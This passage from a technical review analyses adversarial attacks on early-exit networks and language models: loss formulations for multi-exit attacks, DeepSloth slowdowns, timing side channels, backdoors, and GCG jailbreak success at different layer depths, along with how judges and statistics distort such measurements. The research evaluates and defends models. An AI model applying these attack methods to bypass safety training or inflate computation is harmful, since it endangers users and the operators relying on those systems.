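PGD cannot work with these conditions directly. Suppose the attacker wants the picture to get past exit 1, whose confidence is 0.97. Lowering the confidence to 0.92 brings the attacker closer, but the picture still leaves at exit 1, so a score of "passed" or "not passed" does not change. The gradient of such a score is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it does not exist.

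A tester can replace each condition with a penalty that shrinks as the condition comes closer to being met. Let qₖ be the highest probability that exit k gives to any wrong class, and m a small safety margin. For an early exit k, the attack lowers

Jₖ = max(0, τₖ + m − qₖ) + Σ max(0, cⱼ − τⱼ + m),

where the sum runs over the exits before k. If confidence is the top probability and τₖ is above one half, a wrong class that passes the threshold must also be the exit's answer, so the first term covers two conditions at once. For the last exit, the first term becomes the correct class's lead over the best wrong class, plus m, again cut off at zero. With m = 0.02, the penalty for exit 1 falls from 0.09 to 0.04 as its confidence falls from 0.97 to 0.92, and PGD has a direction to follow. A condition that holds with the margin to spare adds nothing to the gradient, and comes back if a later step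 breaks it.

Gradients vanish again when probabilities are close to one. Using the log-odds of the confidence c, log(c/(1 − c)), avoids this. A threshold of 0.90 becomes about 2.2 and a confidence of 0.9999 becomes about 9.2, with a usable slope between them.

The tester can also smooth the thresholds by replacing each stop-or-continue decision with a probability sⱼ = σ((cⱼ − τⱼ)/T), where σ is the logistic function and T sets the amount of smoothing. The picture leaves at exit k with weight sₖ · Π(1 − sⱼ), where the product is over earlier exits, and the attack lowers the weighted probability of the correct class. This takes one search instead of several, but the search may end with a picture that splits its weight between exits, while the real network uses only one. Separate searches seem safer when there are few exits. In either case, the tester has to check each result with the real thresholds.

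### How close published attacks have come

No published study appears to have run the full set of searches against a single multi-exit network. Hu and colleagues and Xu and colleagues measured system accuracy, but their attacks raised the loss of chosen exits without holding earlier exits below their thresholds. Such an attack on exit 3 can fail because the network stops at exit 1 with the correct classification. The full set of searches might therefore yield lower accuracy than they reported.

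The closest published attack is CasA, from *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which targets cascades of separate networks. Such a cascade tries its classifiers in order and returns the first answer proven to stay the same under every permitted change to the input. A small change can make an earlier classifier certify a different answer, which the cascade then returns. The cascade can therefore fail to be robust even when one of its classifiers is proven robust, which earlier work had treated as sufficient. For each classifier, CasA looks for a nearby picture on which that classifier certifies its answer and all earlier ones fail to certify theirs. These requirements have the same structure as the conditions above.

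Certification is also yes-or-no, so Mangal and colleagues used smooth substitutes for it. They raised the chosen classifier's score for its wrong answer and pushed the earlier classifiers towards equal probabilities for all classes. One MNIST cascade had a claimed certified accuracy of 96.33%, but its accuracy under the CasA attack was 11.17%. The best single classifier in that cascade had a soundly certified accuracy of 95.54%. The drop was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where one cascade fell from a claimed 64.87% to 58.15%.

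They also measured how much the substitutes weakened the attack. On another MNIST cascade, the attack reduced accuracy to 4.93% when it used the certifier itself and to 7.67% when it used the substitutes, which ran about 70 times as fast. A smooth version of the exit rule may likewise make the measured accuracy a few points too high.

For language models, Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, attacked cascades in which a small model answers first and a decision module chooses whether to pass the question to a larger one. They compare the cascade's error with that of its final model. If Sₖ is the group of inputs that stop at stage k, then

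cascade error − final model's error = Σ P(Sₖ) · [P(stage k wrong | Sₖ) − P(final model wrong | Sₖ)],

summed over the stages before the last. The same identity holds for the exits of one network. An attacker can widen the difference by sending more inputs to a weak stage, or by making that stage worse on the inputs that stop there.

The attack by Sun and colleagues adds text to the end of the question, alternating between pieces that make the small model wrong and pieces that steer the decision module, while trying not to undo errors already made. It lowered one cascade's accuracy from 78% to 21%, while the larger model alone fell only from 76% to 63% on the same altered questions. The decision module's accuracy in judging the small model's answers fell from 86.5% to 18%. Sun and colleagues argue that a cascade is inherently weaker than its final model, provided that the final model does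 at least as well on every group. Their figures don't meet that condition, since this cascade beat its final model before the attack. The identity still holds, and the loss under attack is too large to depend on the argument.

*Dynamic Neural Network is All You Need* describes an attack that changes the label at every early exit but leaves the label at the final exit unchanged, so a test of only the final exit would show no error. Networks were more vulnerable to this attack when their exits were far apart and their layers depended less on each other.

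The exit rule can also protect the user when the attacker ignores it. Kaya and colleagues tested a network with a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted during training that forces a chosen answer. The full network classified 12% of the triggered pictures correctly. With early exits and a threshold of 0.8, it classified 84% correctly, because most of the pictures exited before the backdoor took effect.

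### DeepSloth: making every picture take the long way

Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, asked whether an attacker could cancel the savings of a multi-exit network. Ordinary attacks turned out to be bad at this, because they often make an early exit confidently wrong, which stops the computation. DeepSloth, their alternative, pushes every early exit towards the uniform distribution u, which gives each class the same probability. It looks for the permitted change v that minimises

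Σ L(Fᵢ(x + v), u),

where Fᵢ is the output of exit i, L is the cross-entropy and the sum covers all exits except the last. With ten classes, the ideal result is a probability of 0.10 for each. That is the lowest possible confidence and the highest possible entropy, so the same attack works against both kinds of threshold. Hong and colleagues used PGD with 30 steps and a limit of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the usual 8/255.

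Their measure of success is efficacy. For each fraction of the full computation, they plot the share of pictures that have already left the network, and take the area under the curve. A network whose pictures all leave at once scores nearly 1, and one that never uses its early exits scores 0. The area under such a curve equals one minus the mean share of the full computation, so an efficacy of 0.77 means that the average picture uses about 23% of the network. (They estimate the area by joining points with straight lines, which makes the conversion approximate.)

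The table shows the results for a VGG-16 with 14 exits on CIFAR-10. The last column is converted from efficacy.

| Attack | Accuracy | Efficacy | Share of full computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 0.77 | about 23% |
| Average attack | 10% | 0.85 | about 15% |
| DeepSloth | 13% | 0.01 | about 99% |
| DeepSloth, adjusted to keep answers right | 81% | 0.02 | about 98% |
| DeepSloth, adjusted to make answers wrong | 4% | 0.01 | about 99% |

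The average attack made the network faster, and also sped up ResNet-56 and MobileNet. Accuracy collapsed under DeepSloth, even though its objective does not include the correct class or the last exit. To control the network's answers, Hong and colleagues tilted the uniform target slightly towards the right class or a wrong one. The version that keeps answers right is the most awkward for a tester, because 81% accuracy would suggest a fairly robust network even though the average image takes more than four times as much computation.

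They also tested a 27-exit ResNet-56, a 14-exit MobileNet and a six-exit MSDNet, on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Efficacy fell to 0.06 or less in every case. The increase in computation depends on how much the early exits were saving before the attack. No attack can make a picture use more than the whole network, so the VGG-16 can need at most about 4.3 times as much computation as before, ignoring the small amount used by the extra classifiers. ResNet-56 on Tiny ImageNet started at an efficacy of 0.25, so its limit is about 1.3 times.

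DeepSloth was weaker when the attacker did not know the network. Pictures made for an MSDNet lowered the VGG-16's efficacy from 0.77 to 0.63, but pictures made for the VGG-16 barely slowed the MSDNet (0.89 to 0.87). Pictures made for a substitute VGG-16 lowered the victim's efficacy to 0.66 when the substitute was trained on a tenth of the victim's data, and to 0.63 when it was trained on CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10. The attack also affected SkipNet, which has no exits and skips blocks instead. SkipNet's computational saving fell from about 50% to 32%, and its accuracy from about 94% to 37%. A single change added to every picture, which the attacker can compute once and reuse, lowered the VGG-16's efficacy to 0.62.

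The slowdown matters most where the network is split between a small device and a distant server. Hong and colleagues split an MSDNet after its first exit, so the device sent a picture to the server only when that exit was not confident. On CIFAR-10, the device sent 5% of ordinary pictures and 96% of attacked ones, and the mean delay rose from 0.5 to about 11 milliseconds. On Tiny ImageNet, the device sent 67% of pictures even without an attack, so the delay rose less, from 7.4 to about 11 milliseconds. The paper's abstract gives the amplification as 1.5 to 5 times, but the CIFAR-10 delay grew more than twentyfold. The factor of 5 fits the ratio of the extra delay to the time the attacker takes per picture, about 2 milliseconds.

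### Why adversarial training did not restore the savings

Hong and colleagues trained the VGG-16 against several attacks and tested each version again. Every entry gives efficacy and accuracy.

| Training | No attack | Average attack | DeepSloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures only | 0.77 / 89% | 0.85 / 10% | 0.01 / 13% |
| PGD on single exits | 0.61 / 72% | 0.64 / 23% | 0.33 / 70% |
| Average attack | 0.53 / 72% | 0.47 / 35% | 0.32 / 70% |
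| DeepSloth | 0.74 / 72% | 0.82 / 14% | 0.44 / 67% |
| DeepSloth and PGD | 0.61 / 73% | 0.63 / 23% | 0.33 / 70% |

DeepSloth lowers the PGD-trained network's accuracy by only two points, but it cuts the network's efficacy by nearly half, from 0.61 to 0.33. The network was trained against attacks that cause wrong answers, so its exits learned to rank the correct class first. That is not enough to keep the class's probability above the threshold for exiting early.

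The defence also has a price when nobody attacks. The PGD-trained network uses about 39% of the full computation on ordinary pictures, compared with 23% for the undefended one, probably because its exits are less confident. Under DeepSloth, the figures are 67% and 99%. If a share a of all pictures is attacked, the two networks use

0.39 + 0.28a and 0.23 + 0.76a

of the full computation. Adversarial training therefore saves computation only if more than a third of the pictures come from an attacker. Training on DeepSloth pictures avoids most of this cost, but leaves the network 14% accurate under the average attack, and adding PGD pictures brings the cost back.

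### Slowdowns in language models and newer surveys

Two studies from 2023 applied the idea to text. *Dynamic Transformers Provide a False Sense of Efficiency* (2023) introduced SAME, an attack on multi-exit language models, and tested it on eight tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests. Some of the models stopped when entropy was low, while others used a patience rule, which stops once several exits in a row agree. Low confidence alone does not delay a patience rule, so an attacker has to make the exits disagree.

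WAFFLE, from *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown* (2023), again pushes the outputs of early exits towards the uniform distribution, but does so by changing words while keeping the text natural to read. As with images, existing attacks on accuracy caused little slowdown. WAFFLE slowed down all three exit rules tested, and its texts also worked on models and rules they were not made for. Defended models either lost much of their computational saving or kept it but became much less accurate.

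The survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) lists four attacks on multi-exit networks. DeepSloth and SAME alter the input. EfficFrog and a 2024 attack by Huang and colleagues interfere with training so that the trained network seldom uses its early exits. A test that alters only inputs is not designed to detect this, but measuring the share of unaltered inputs that leave at each exit might reveal it.

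Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, place these attacks in a wider group that includes prompts that make a chatbot generate very long answers. Their main addition is to ask when extra computation becomes a failure. For example, a 10-millisecond delay makes a controller miss its deadline if it has only 5 milliseconds to spare, but not if it has 20. They recommend reporting response times for the slowest 5% and 1% of responses as well as the median. They also recommend reporting the increase in missed deadlines in percentage points, since a well-built system misses almost none without an attack. Finally, they ask studies to report the resources the attacker uses, and name DeepSloth as one of the few that do.

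### When the exit gives away the input

The choice of exit can also leak information. Tian and colleagues consider a cloud provider that supplies the network and measures response times, but cannot see the user's picture, the answer or anything inside the network. The provider trains the network so that pictures with a certain property, such as showing a white man, tend to leave at one chosen exit. Each exit takes a different amount of time, so the provider can infer the property from the response time. In their tests, Tian and colleagues identified the exit from the response time in more than 99% of cases.

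The training makes the chosen exit confident on pictures with the property and unsure about the rest. It does the opposite at earlier exits, so that the target pictures do not leave too soon. The full attack imposes the same confidence conditions by changing the picture instead of the network's parameters. Without the part of the training for earlier exits, the share of target pictures that reached the chosen exit fell from 85% to under 1% on CIFAR-10.

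Averaged over ten properties, 79% of the pictures that left at the chosen exit had the property, and 71% of the pictures with the property left there. The first figure, the precision, ranged from about 43% for one type of breast tissue to about 97% for photographs of children. Accuracy on the network's official task fell by at most 1.3 points, and the speed-up fell by less than 0.1 for eight of the ten properties.

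Someone who controls the network can therefore change which exit pictures use with little effect on the answers. The overall share of pictures leaving at each exit may not reveal the change either, because each property applied to fewer than a fifth of the pictures. A user with labelled test pictures could compare these shares across groups of people, but would need to suspect the right property to choose the groups.

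### Exit shares, mean computation and budgets

Besides accuracy, a report on a network with dynamic inference needs to give the share of inputs that leave at each exit and the mean computation per input, both with and without the attack. The mean isn't enough by itself because different shares can produce the same mean. For example, the network runs two blocks on average whether half the inputs leave at exit 1 and half at exit 3, or all of them leave at exit 2. But if the device holds only the first block, it sends half the inputs to the server in the first case and all of them in the second.

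Accuracy and computation should be measured on the same altered inputs. Combining the lowest accuracy under one attack with the most computation under another may describe a result no attacker can achieve. In one of Sun and colleagues' cascades, the setting aimed at accuracy lowered it from 78% to 23% but also reduced the token cost from 13.4 to 7.3. The setting aimed at token cost raised it to 22.5 but left accuracy at 63%, because the larger model corrected many errors. DeepSloth both lowered accuracy and increased computation on the VGG-16, whose exits share their layers.

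Thresholds chosen on ordinary data do not guarantee that the network stays within its computation budget under attack. In the *NEO-KD* example, two thirds of the validation pictures leave at exit 1 and a sixth at each of the other two exits. If every block costs the same, the average is 1.5 blocks per picture, so a budget of 1,500 blocks covers 1,000 pictures. This calculation assumes that new pictures produce the same spread of confidences, and a slowdown attack changes that spread. Suppose an attacker alters 200 of the 1,000 pictures so that they run all three blocks. Those 200 use 600 blocks, and the remaining 900 blocks are enough for only 600 of the 800 unaltered pictures. The other 200 unaltered pictures get no answer, even if every answer the network returns is right.

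The operator could lower the thresholds as confidence falls. *Beyond Greedy Exits* (2025) describes a method that adjusts the threshold during use, without labels, when the data shift. An attacker is harder to handle than a natural shift, because the attacker can respond to the adjustment. If altered pictures drive the threshold down from 0.90 to 0.60, the network is fast again, but exit 1 will now return a wrong class with a probability of only 0.60. Hong and colleagues suggest leaving the thresholds alone and flagging users whose inputs continue beyond the early exits unusually often. This requires a record of how often inputs normally stop at each exit, and it would also flag honest users whose pictures are hard to classify.

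## Do exits of language models differ in how easily they are attacked?

A language model with exits can stop partway through its layers and still write an answer. Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026), in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, attacked two such models. In one, the shallowest exit gave far fewer harmful answers than the full model, and in the other the exits barely differed. An earlier study of models that take both images and text found early exits to be more harmful, at least according to its automatic judge. Both results depend on how the tester separates a refusal from a useless answer.

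### Exits that write text

A large language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the text so far passes through a stack of layers, and a component called the language-model head turns the last layer's output into a probability for every possible next token. An exit uses the output of an earlier layer instead. In *Balcony* (Jamialahmadi, Kavehzadeh and colleagues, 2025), each exit adds one layer of its own and then uses the same head as the full model. Training adjusts only the added layers, with the goal of matching the full model's probabilities. The smallest exit built on LLaMA3-8B has about half of the full model's parameters and a mean score of 63.2% on five standard tests, compared with 74.3% for the full model.

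An answer to a harmful request has no single correct wording, so adversarial accuracy does not apply. Testers instead use attacks called jailbreaks to try to make the model comply with a list of harmful requests, such as the public sets HarmBench and AdvBench. A judge, usually another language model, classifies each response as harmful or not. The attack success rate is the share of requests whose responses are judged harmful. A lower rate looks safer, though the remaining responses include evasions and nonsense as well as refusals.

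### Attack success at four depths

Najmuldeen and Mousavi added Balcony exits to LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B after layers 15, 18 and 21 of 32. They ran GCG, an automated attack, for 150 steps on 50 requests from HarmBench and 50 from AdvBench, and used HarmBench's classifier to judge the answers. Each answer came from one fixed exit (static inference), so they did not test a rule that chooses the exit.

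On HarmBench, the attack succeeded on 36% of requests at exit 15 of the LLaMA2 model and on 44% at full depth. On AdvBench, the rates were 46% and 54%. The table gives the results for the LLaMA3 model, with the 95% interval for each HarmBench rate. The last column gives the plain mean of the model's scores on six multiple-choice tests without an attack.

| Exit | HarmBench | 95% interval | AdvBench | Mean test score |
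|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4% | 1.1% to 13.5% | 2% | 49% |
| 18 | 12% | 5.6% to 23.8% | 0% | 58% |
| 21 | 12% | 5.6% to 23.8% | 12% | 62% |
| Full model | 28% | 17.5% to 41.7% | 28% | 71% |

The mean attack success rate on HarmBench over the four exits is 14%, half the full model's rate and more than three times that of exit 15. An attacker could exceed this average if the system chooses the exit by how many queries arrive per second, as Jamialahmadi and colleagues suggest. The attacker could wait for a quiet hour, when the full model answers, and succeed 28% of the time.

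Najmuldeen and Mousavi optimised a separate attack against each exit and measured its success at that same exit. One passage in the paper mentions attacks that "transfer" to early exits, but the descriptions of the attack losses and utility tests make the procedure clear. The success rates are therefore the diagonal of the target-by-reading matrix, and exit 15's low rate is not caused by a mismatch between the exit attacked and the exit measured.

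The rest of the matrix is missing, so nobody can tell from these rates how often an attack made for the full model would also work at exit 15. It might even work better than attacking exit 15 directly, since the direct attack made less progress there than at the other exits. At exit 15 of the LLaMA3 model, the attack's loss stayed clearly above that of the other exits for all 150 steps and ended about three times as high as the full model's. Najmuldeen and Mousavi take this as a sign that shallow exits are harder to attack. But the loss is a cross-entropy on text, and a weaker language model has a higher cross-entropy on most text, whether harmful or not.

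### What 50 requests can show

Each percentage is out of 50 requests, so the 4% at exit 15 is two requests and the 28% at full depth is fourteen. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the usual normal approximation for test sets of this size. For 4%, that approximation gives an interval from −1.4% to 9.4%, which includes impossible negative rates, and for the 0% on AdvBench it gives an interval of zero width. The intervals in the table use Wilson's method, which avoids both problems and gives 0% to 7.1% for 0 out of 50.

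The same 50 requests presumably went to every exit, so a comparison of two exits should rest on the requests where their results differ, not just on whether their intervals overlap. If both requests that succeeded at exit 15 of the LLaMA3 model also succeeded at full depth, then 12 requests succeeded only at full depth and none only at exit 15. Chance would produce so uneven a split about once in 2,000 times. If no request succeeded at both exits, then 14 succeeded only at full depth and 2 only at exit 15, a split that chance would produce about once in 240 times. The difference between these two exits is therefore convincing however much their successes overlap.

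For LLaMA2, the same reasoning gives the opposite result. The attack succeeded on 18 HarmBench requests at exit 15 and on 22 at full depth. The evidence for a difference is strongest if only four requests had different outcomes at the two depths, all in the same direction, and even then chance would produce such a split one time in eight. AdvBench has the same gap of four requests (23 and 27). Neither benchmark alone can establish that LLaMA2's shallow exits are more robust, although Najmuldeen and Mousavi describe shallow exits as consistently so. Pooling the two benchmarks gives 41 successes against 49, which could be strong evidence or almost none, depending on how many requests the attack succeeded on at both depths.

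These calculations account only for the choice of requests. The attack also involves chance, so a second run against the same exit might succeed on different requests.

### Early exits in an image encoder

In a vision-language model, an image encoder turns a picture into features, and a language model processes them together with the user's text. In *Layer-wise Alignment*, Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2025) took the features from an earlier encoder layer than the one used in training. This is an exit in a different sense, because the language model still runs all its layers and the exit has no trained classifier or extra layer of its own.

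They tested LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Llama 3.2 Vision with harmful text requests, each paired with a harmless picture. They did not alter the picture or the text to fool the model, so their "attack success rate" measures how often a plain harmful request succeeds when the features come from an unfamiliar layer. They argue that safety training covered only the usual features, so the language model did not learn to handle features from other layers safely.

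In all three models, the rate of harmful answers depended on the layer. The detailed figures are for LLaVA-1.5, whose encoder has 24 layers. The model Llama Guard classified responses as safe or unsafe, and three volunteers rated a sample without knowing which layer had produced each one. One test set paired ten requests with ten pictures, and the other combined AdvBench requests with ordinary photographs. The last column gives accuracy on harmless questions about pictures.

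| Exit layers | Ten by ten, Llama Guard | Ten by ten, people | AdvBench, Llama Guard | AdvBench, people | Harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 75.4% | 29.5% | 83.3% | 39.7% | 24.8% |
| 9–16 | 70.0% | 55.1% | 53.5% | 83.3% | 47.3% |
| 17–24 | 48.5% | 66.0% | 51.2% | 64.4% | 74.1% |

Llama Guard rated responses from the earliest exits as the most harmful in both test sets, while the volunteers rated them as the least harmful. Bachu and colleagues present the human ratings as support for their training method and do not discuss the reversed order. Each volunteer rated 200 responses. If these were spread evenly over the layer groups, the test sets and the versions before and after training, each human figure is based on only about 17 responses. However, the volunteers agreed closely with one another and the reversal appears in both test sets, so it is hard to dismiss.

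The two studies therefore contradict each other less than they seem to. When answers are judged automatically, early exits are safer in the LLaMA3 model and more harmful in LLaVA-1.5. When people judge the answers, LLaVA-1.5's earliest exits also give the fewest harmful ones, but these exits can answer the fewest harmless questions too. The studies cut short different parts of a model, so we can't predict the result of one from the other. Bachu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which skipping layers of the language models Vicuna and Llama 2 made them more vulnerable to adversarial inputs.

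Bachu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning from human preferences to train the language model to respond safely to features from a chosen early layer. On the ten-by-ten set, the mean rate over the layer groups fell from 64.6% to 38.0% according to Llama Guard, and from 50.2% to 16.7% according to the volunteers. Ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers lowered the Llama Guard figure only to 55.1%. Accuracy on harmless questions changed by less than one point in every group. The training worked unevenly across layers. On the AdvBench set, the Llama Guard rate for the last eight layers fell from 51.2% to 21.6%, but the rate for the first eight was still 67.9%. The method trains for one layer at a time, and Bachu and colleagues leave training for all layers at once to future work.

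### Refusal or incapacity?

An exit can have a low success rate because it refuses harmful requests or because it cannot write a useful answer to anything. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) separates willingness from capability and reports that most earlier judges gave high scores to responses that were willing but useless. If a judge counts only useful harmful answers, then

success rate = share of requests attempted × share of attempts that are useful.

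An exit can score 4% by attempting 80% of requests and giving useful help in 5% of those attempts, or by attempting 5% of requests and giving useful help in 80% of those attempts. Better training of the exit layers could turn the first kind of exit into a serious risk, so its low score is not a reliable sign of safety.

Responses from LLaVA-1.5 show how a judge can confuse the two in either direction. At exit 7, one response stated that the model could do what the user asked but gave no instructions, and Llama Guard labelled that response unsafe. After the safety training, the responses to harmful requests at exits 9 and 13 were apologies for not understanding the question, which count as safe but are not clearly refusals. The responses at exits 15 and 19 were explicit refusals.

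It is doubtful that the LLaMA models refused many harmful requests even before they were attacked. Najmuldeen and Mousavi call them both "pretrained" and "safety-aligned", terms that usually refer to different versions of a model. Their full LLaMA2 model scores 40.9% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) gives 41.8% for the pretrained version and 46.4% for the chat version, which has had safety training. This suggests that they used the pretrained version. A pretrained model may answer many harmful requests without any attack, and Najmuldeen and Mousavi do not report how many each exit answered without one.

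The LLaMA3 exits also seem unusually weak. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, exit 15 scores 47.6%, compared with 70.0% for the exit of the same size in Jamialahmadi and colleagues' paper. On PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning, the scores are 63.4% and 75.0%. The scoring rules may differ, but the full models score within about four points of each other on these tests. The LLaMA2 exits of that size nearly match the published ones (61.7% and 64.9% on ARC-Easy). Najmuldeen and Mousavi argue that training cannot explain the difference between their two models, because both had the same exits and training data. But these scores suggest the exit training may have worked much less well on LLaMA3.

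Incapacity probably does not fully explain why attacks succeed less often at some exits. Exit 21 of the LLaMA3 model has a higher mean test score than exit 15 of the LLaMA2 model (62% against 56%), yet the attack succeeded on 12% of HarmBench requests at the LLaMA3 exit and 36% at the LLaMA2 exit. Between exits 15 and 18 of the LLaMA3 model, the MMLU score rises from 31.0% to 61.4%, while the number of successful attacks rises by four on HarmBench and falls by one on AdvBench. However, a model that can pick the right answer from a list may still be unable to write several coherent paragraphs, which harmful requests usually call for.

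Najmuldeen and Mousavi also measured utility with the attack text added to the test questions. The LLaMA3 model's mean score fell by at most 1.3 points at any exit. The LLaMA2 model's fell by 4 to 6 points, mostly because its ARC-Easy score fell by 13 to 20 points. They conclude that degraded capability under attack cannot explain the robustness of shallow exits. However, these results rule out only the possibility that the attack damages shallow exits more than deep ones. The shallow exits were already weaker without the attack, and Najmuldeen and Mousavi themselves link the LLaMA3 model's low rates to how little capability has formed at that depth.

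Scores on unrelated questions may also fail to reflect damage to the jailbroken answers. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) used questions with known answers to measure how accurate a model was after a successful attack. Some attacks lowered accuracy by up to 91%, and the loss had no clear relation to the success rate. The paper did not find that larger models lost less. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models and found that the loss shrank as the models became more capable. It was minimal for the strongest, Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort, though losses tended to persist on tasks that require much reasoning. If the same holds within one model, a successful attack at a deep exit may do more harm than one at a shallow exit, but a plain success rate counts them equally.

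A tester can distinguish refusal from inability by sorting each exit's responses to harmful requests, with and without the attack, into refusals, useless attempts and useful harmful answers. The tester should also measure utility on harmless requests that need answers of similar length and form. A shallow exit that answers the harmless requests well and declines the harmful ones has a safety property. If it gives useful answers to neither, the results mainly show that the exit is weak.

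### How far to trust one success rate

An attack's measured success rate can depend more on the judge than on the exit. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran GCG against a Llama 2 model on 50 AdvBench requests. The success rate was 34% when they counted every response without a typical refusal phrase as a success, 4% when they used a trained classifier, and 18% when they used a language model that also scored usefulness. This 30-point spread is larger than the 24-point gap between the shallowest exit and the full LLaMA3 model on HarmBench. For attacks that use less common languages, the mean success rate over three models was 96.0% with the refusal phrases and 2.7% with the usefulness score. Many of the responses had only translated the request.

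*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several judges, including the HarmBench classifier that Najmuldeen and Mousavi used, with human labels. On a balanced set of responses to plain harmful requests, the classifier matched the human labels 45% of the time for one model and 58% for another, where guessing would give 50%. The test was hard because people labelled only responses that a different judge had already flagged as harmful. The classifier should do better on a mixture that includes plain refusals. But with only two successes at exit 15, correcting one wrong verdict would halve the attack success rate or raise it by half.

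If a judge's errors differ between exits, equally vulnerable exits can appear to differ. Errors that are the same at every exit would distort all the rates in a similar way. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) warns about errors that differ between systems, and describes two equally vulnerable systems with expected measured rates of 46% and 60%. For exits, suppose the true success rate is 20% at both a deep and a shallow exit, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses at each. If it recognises 90% of the harmful answers from the deep exit but only 50% of the clumsier ones from the shallow exit, the measured rates are 22% and 14%. Such a difference is plausible, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* found judges slightly less accurate on the outputs of smaller models.

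Testing with a single attack setting also understates what an attacker can do. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran one attack with 36 settings against three models. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the best setting succeeded on 17% of requests and the average setting on 2.7%, but for 43% of requests at least one setting succeeded. They call this figure union coverage, which equals 100% minus the per-example worst case, and recommend publishing it together with the best and mean rates. The mean, like any average over attacks, depends on how many weak settings the tester includes.

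Najmuldeen and Mousavi used the same attack and setting at every exit, so a different setting might considerably raise the 4% attack success rate at exit 15. Union coverage can also be calculated across exits, by counting each request for which an attack succeeds at any exit. For the LLaMA3 model on HarmBench, the attacks succeeded on 2, 6, 6 and 14 of the 50 requests at the four exits. At least one exit therefore gave a harmful answer to between 14 and 28 requests, or 28% to 56%. Narrowing that range would require the results for each request.

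Repeated attempts raise the rate further. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 the same 50 requests 100 times each, with no attack and an ordinary amount of randomness in the model's answers. By the usefulness score, no request succeeded when sent once, but half succeeded at least once in 100 tries. In an informal check by hand, the figure for 100 tries was about 42%. If an exit has a 4% chance of giving a harmful answer on each attempt, ten independent attempts have a 34% chance of producing at least one. A comparison of exits should therefore allow the same number of attempts at each, and preferably show how success grows with that number.
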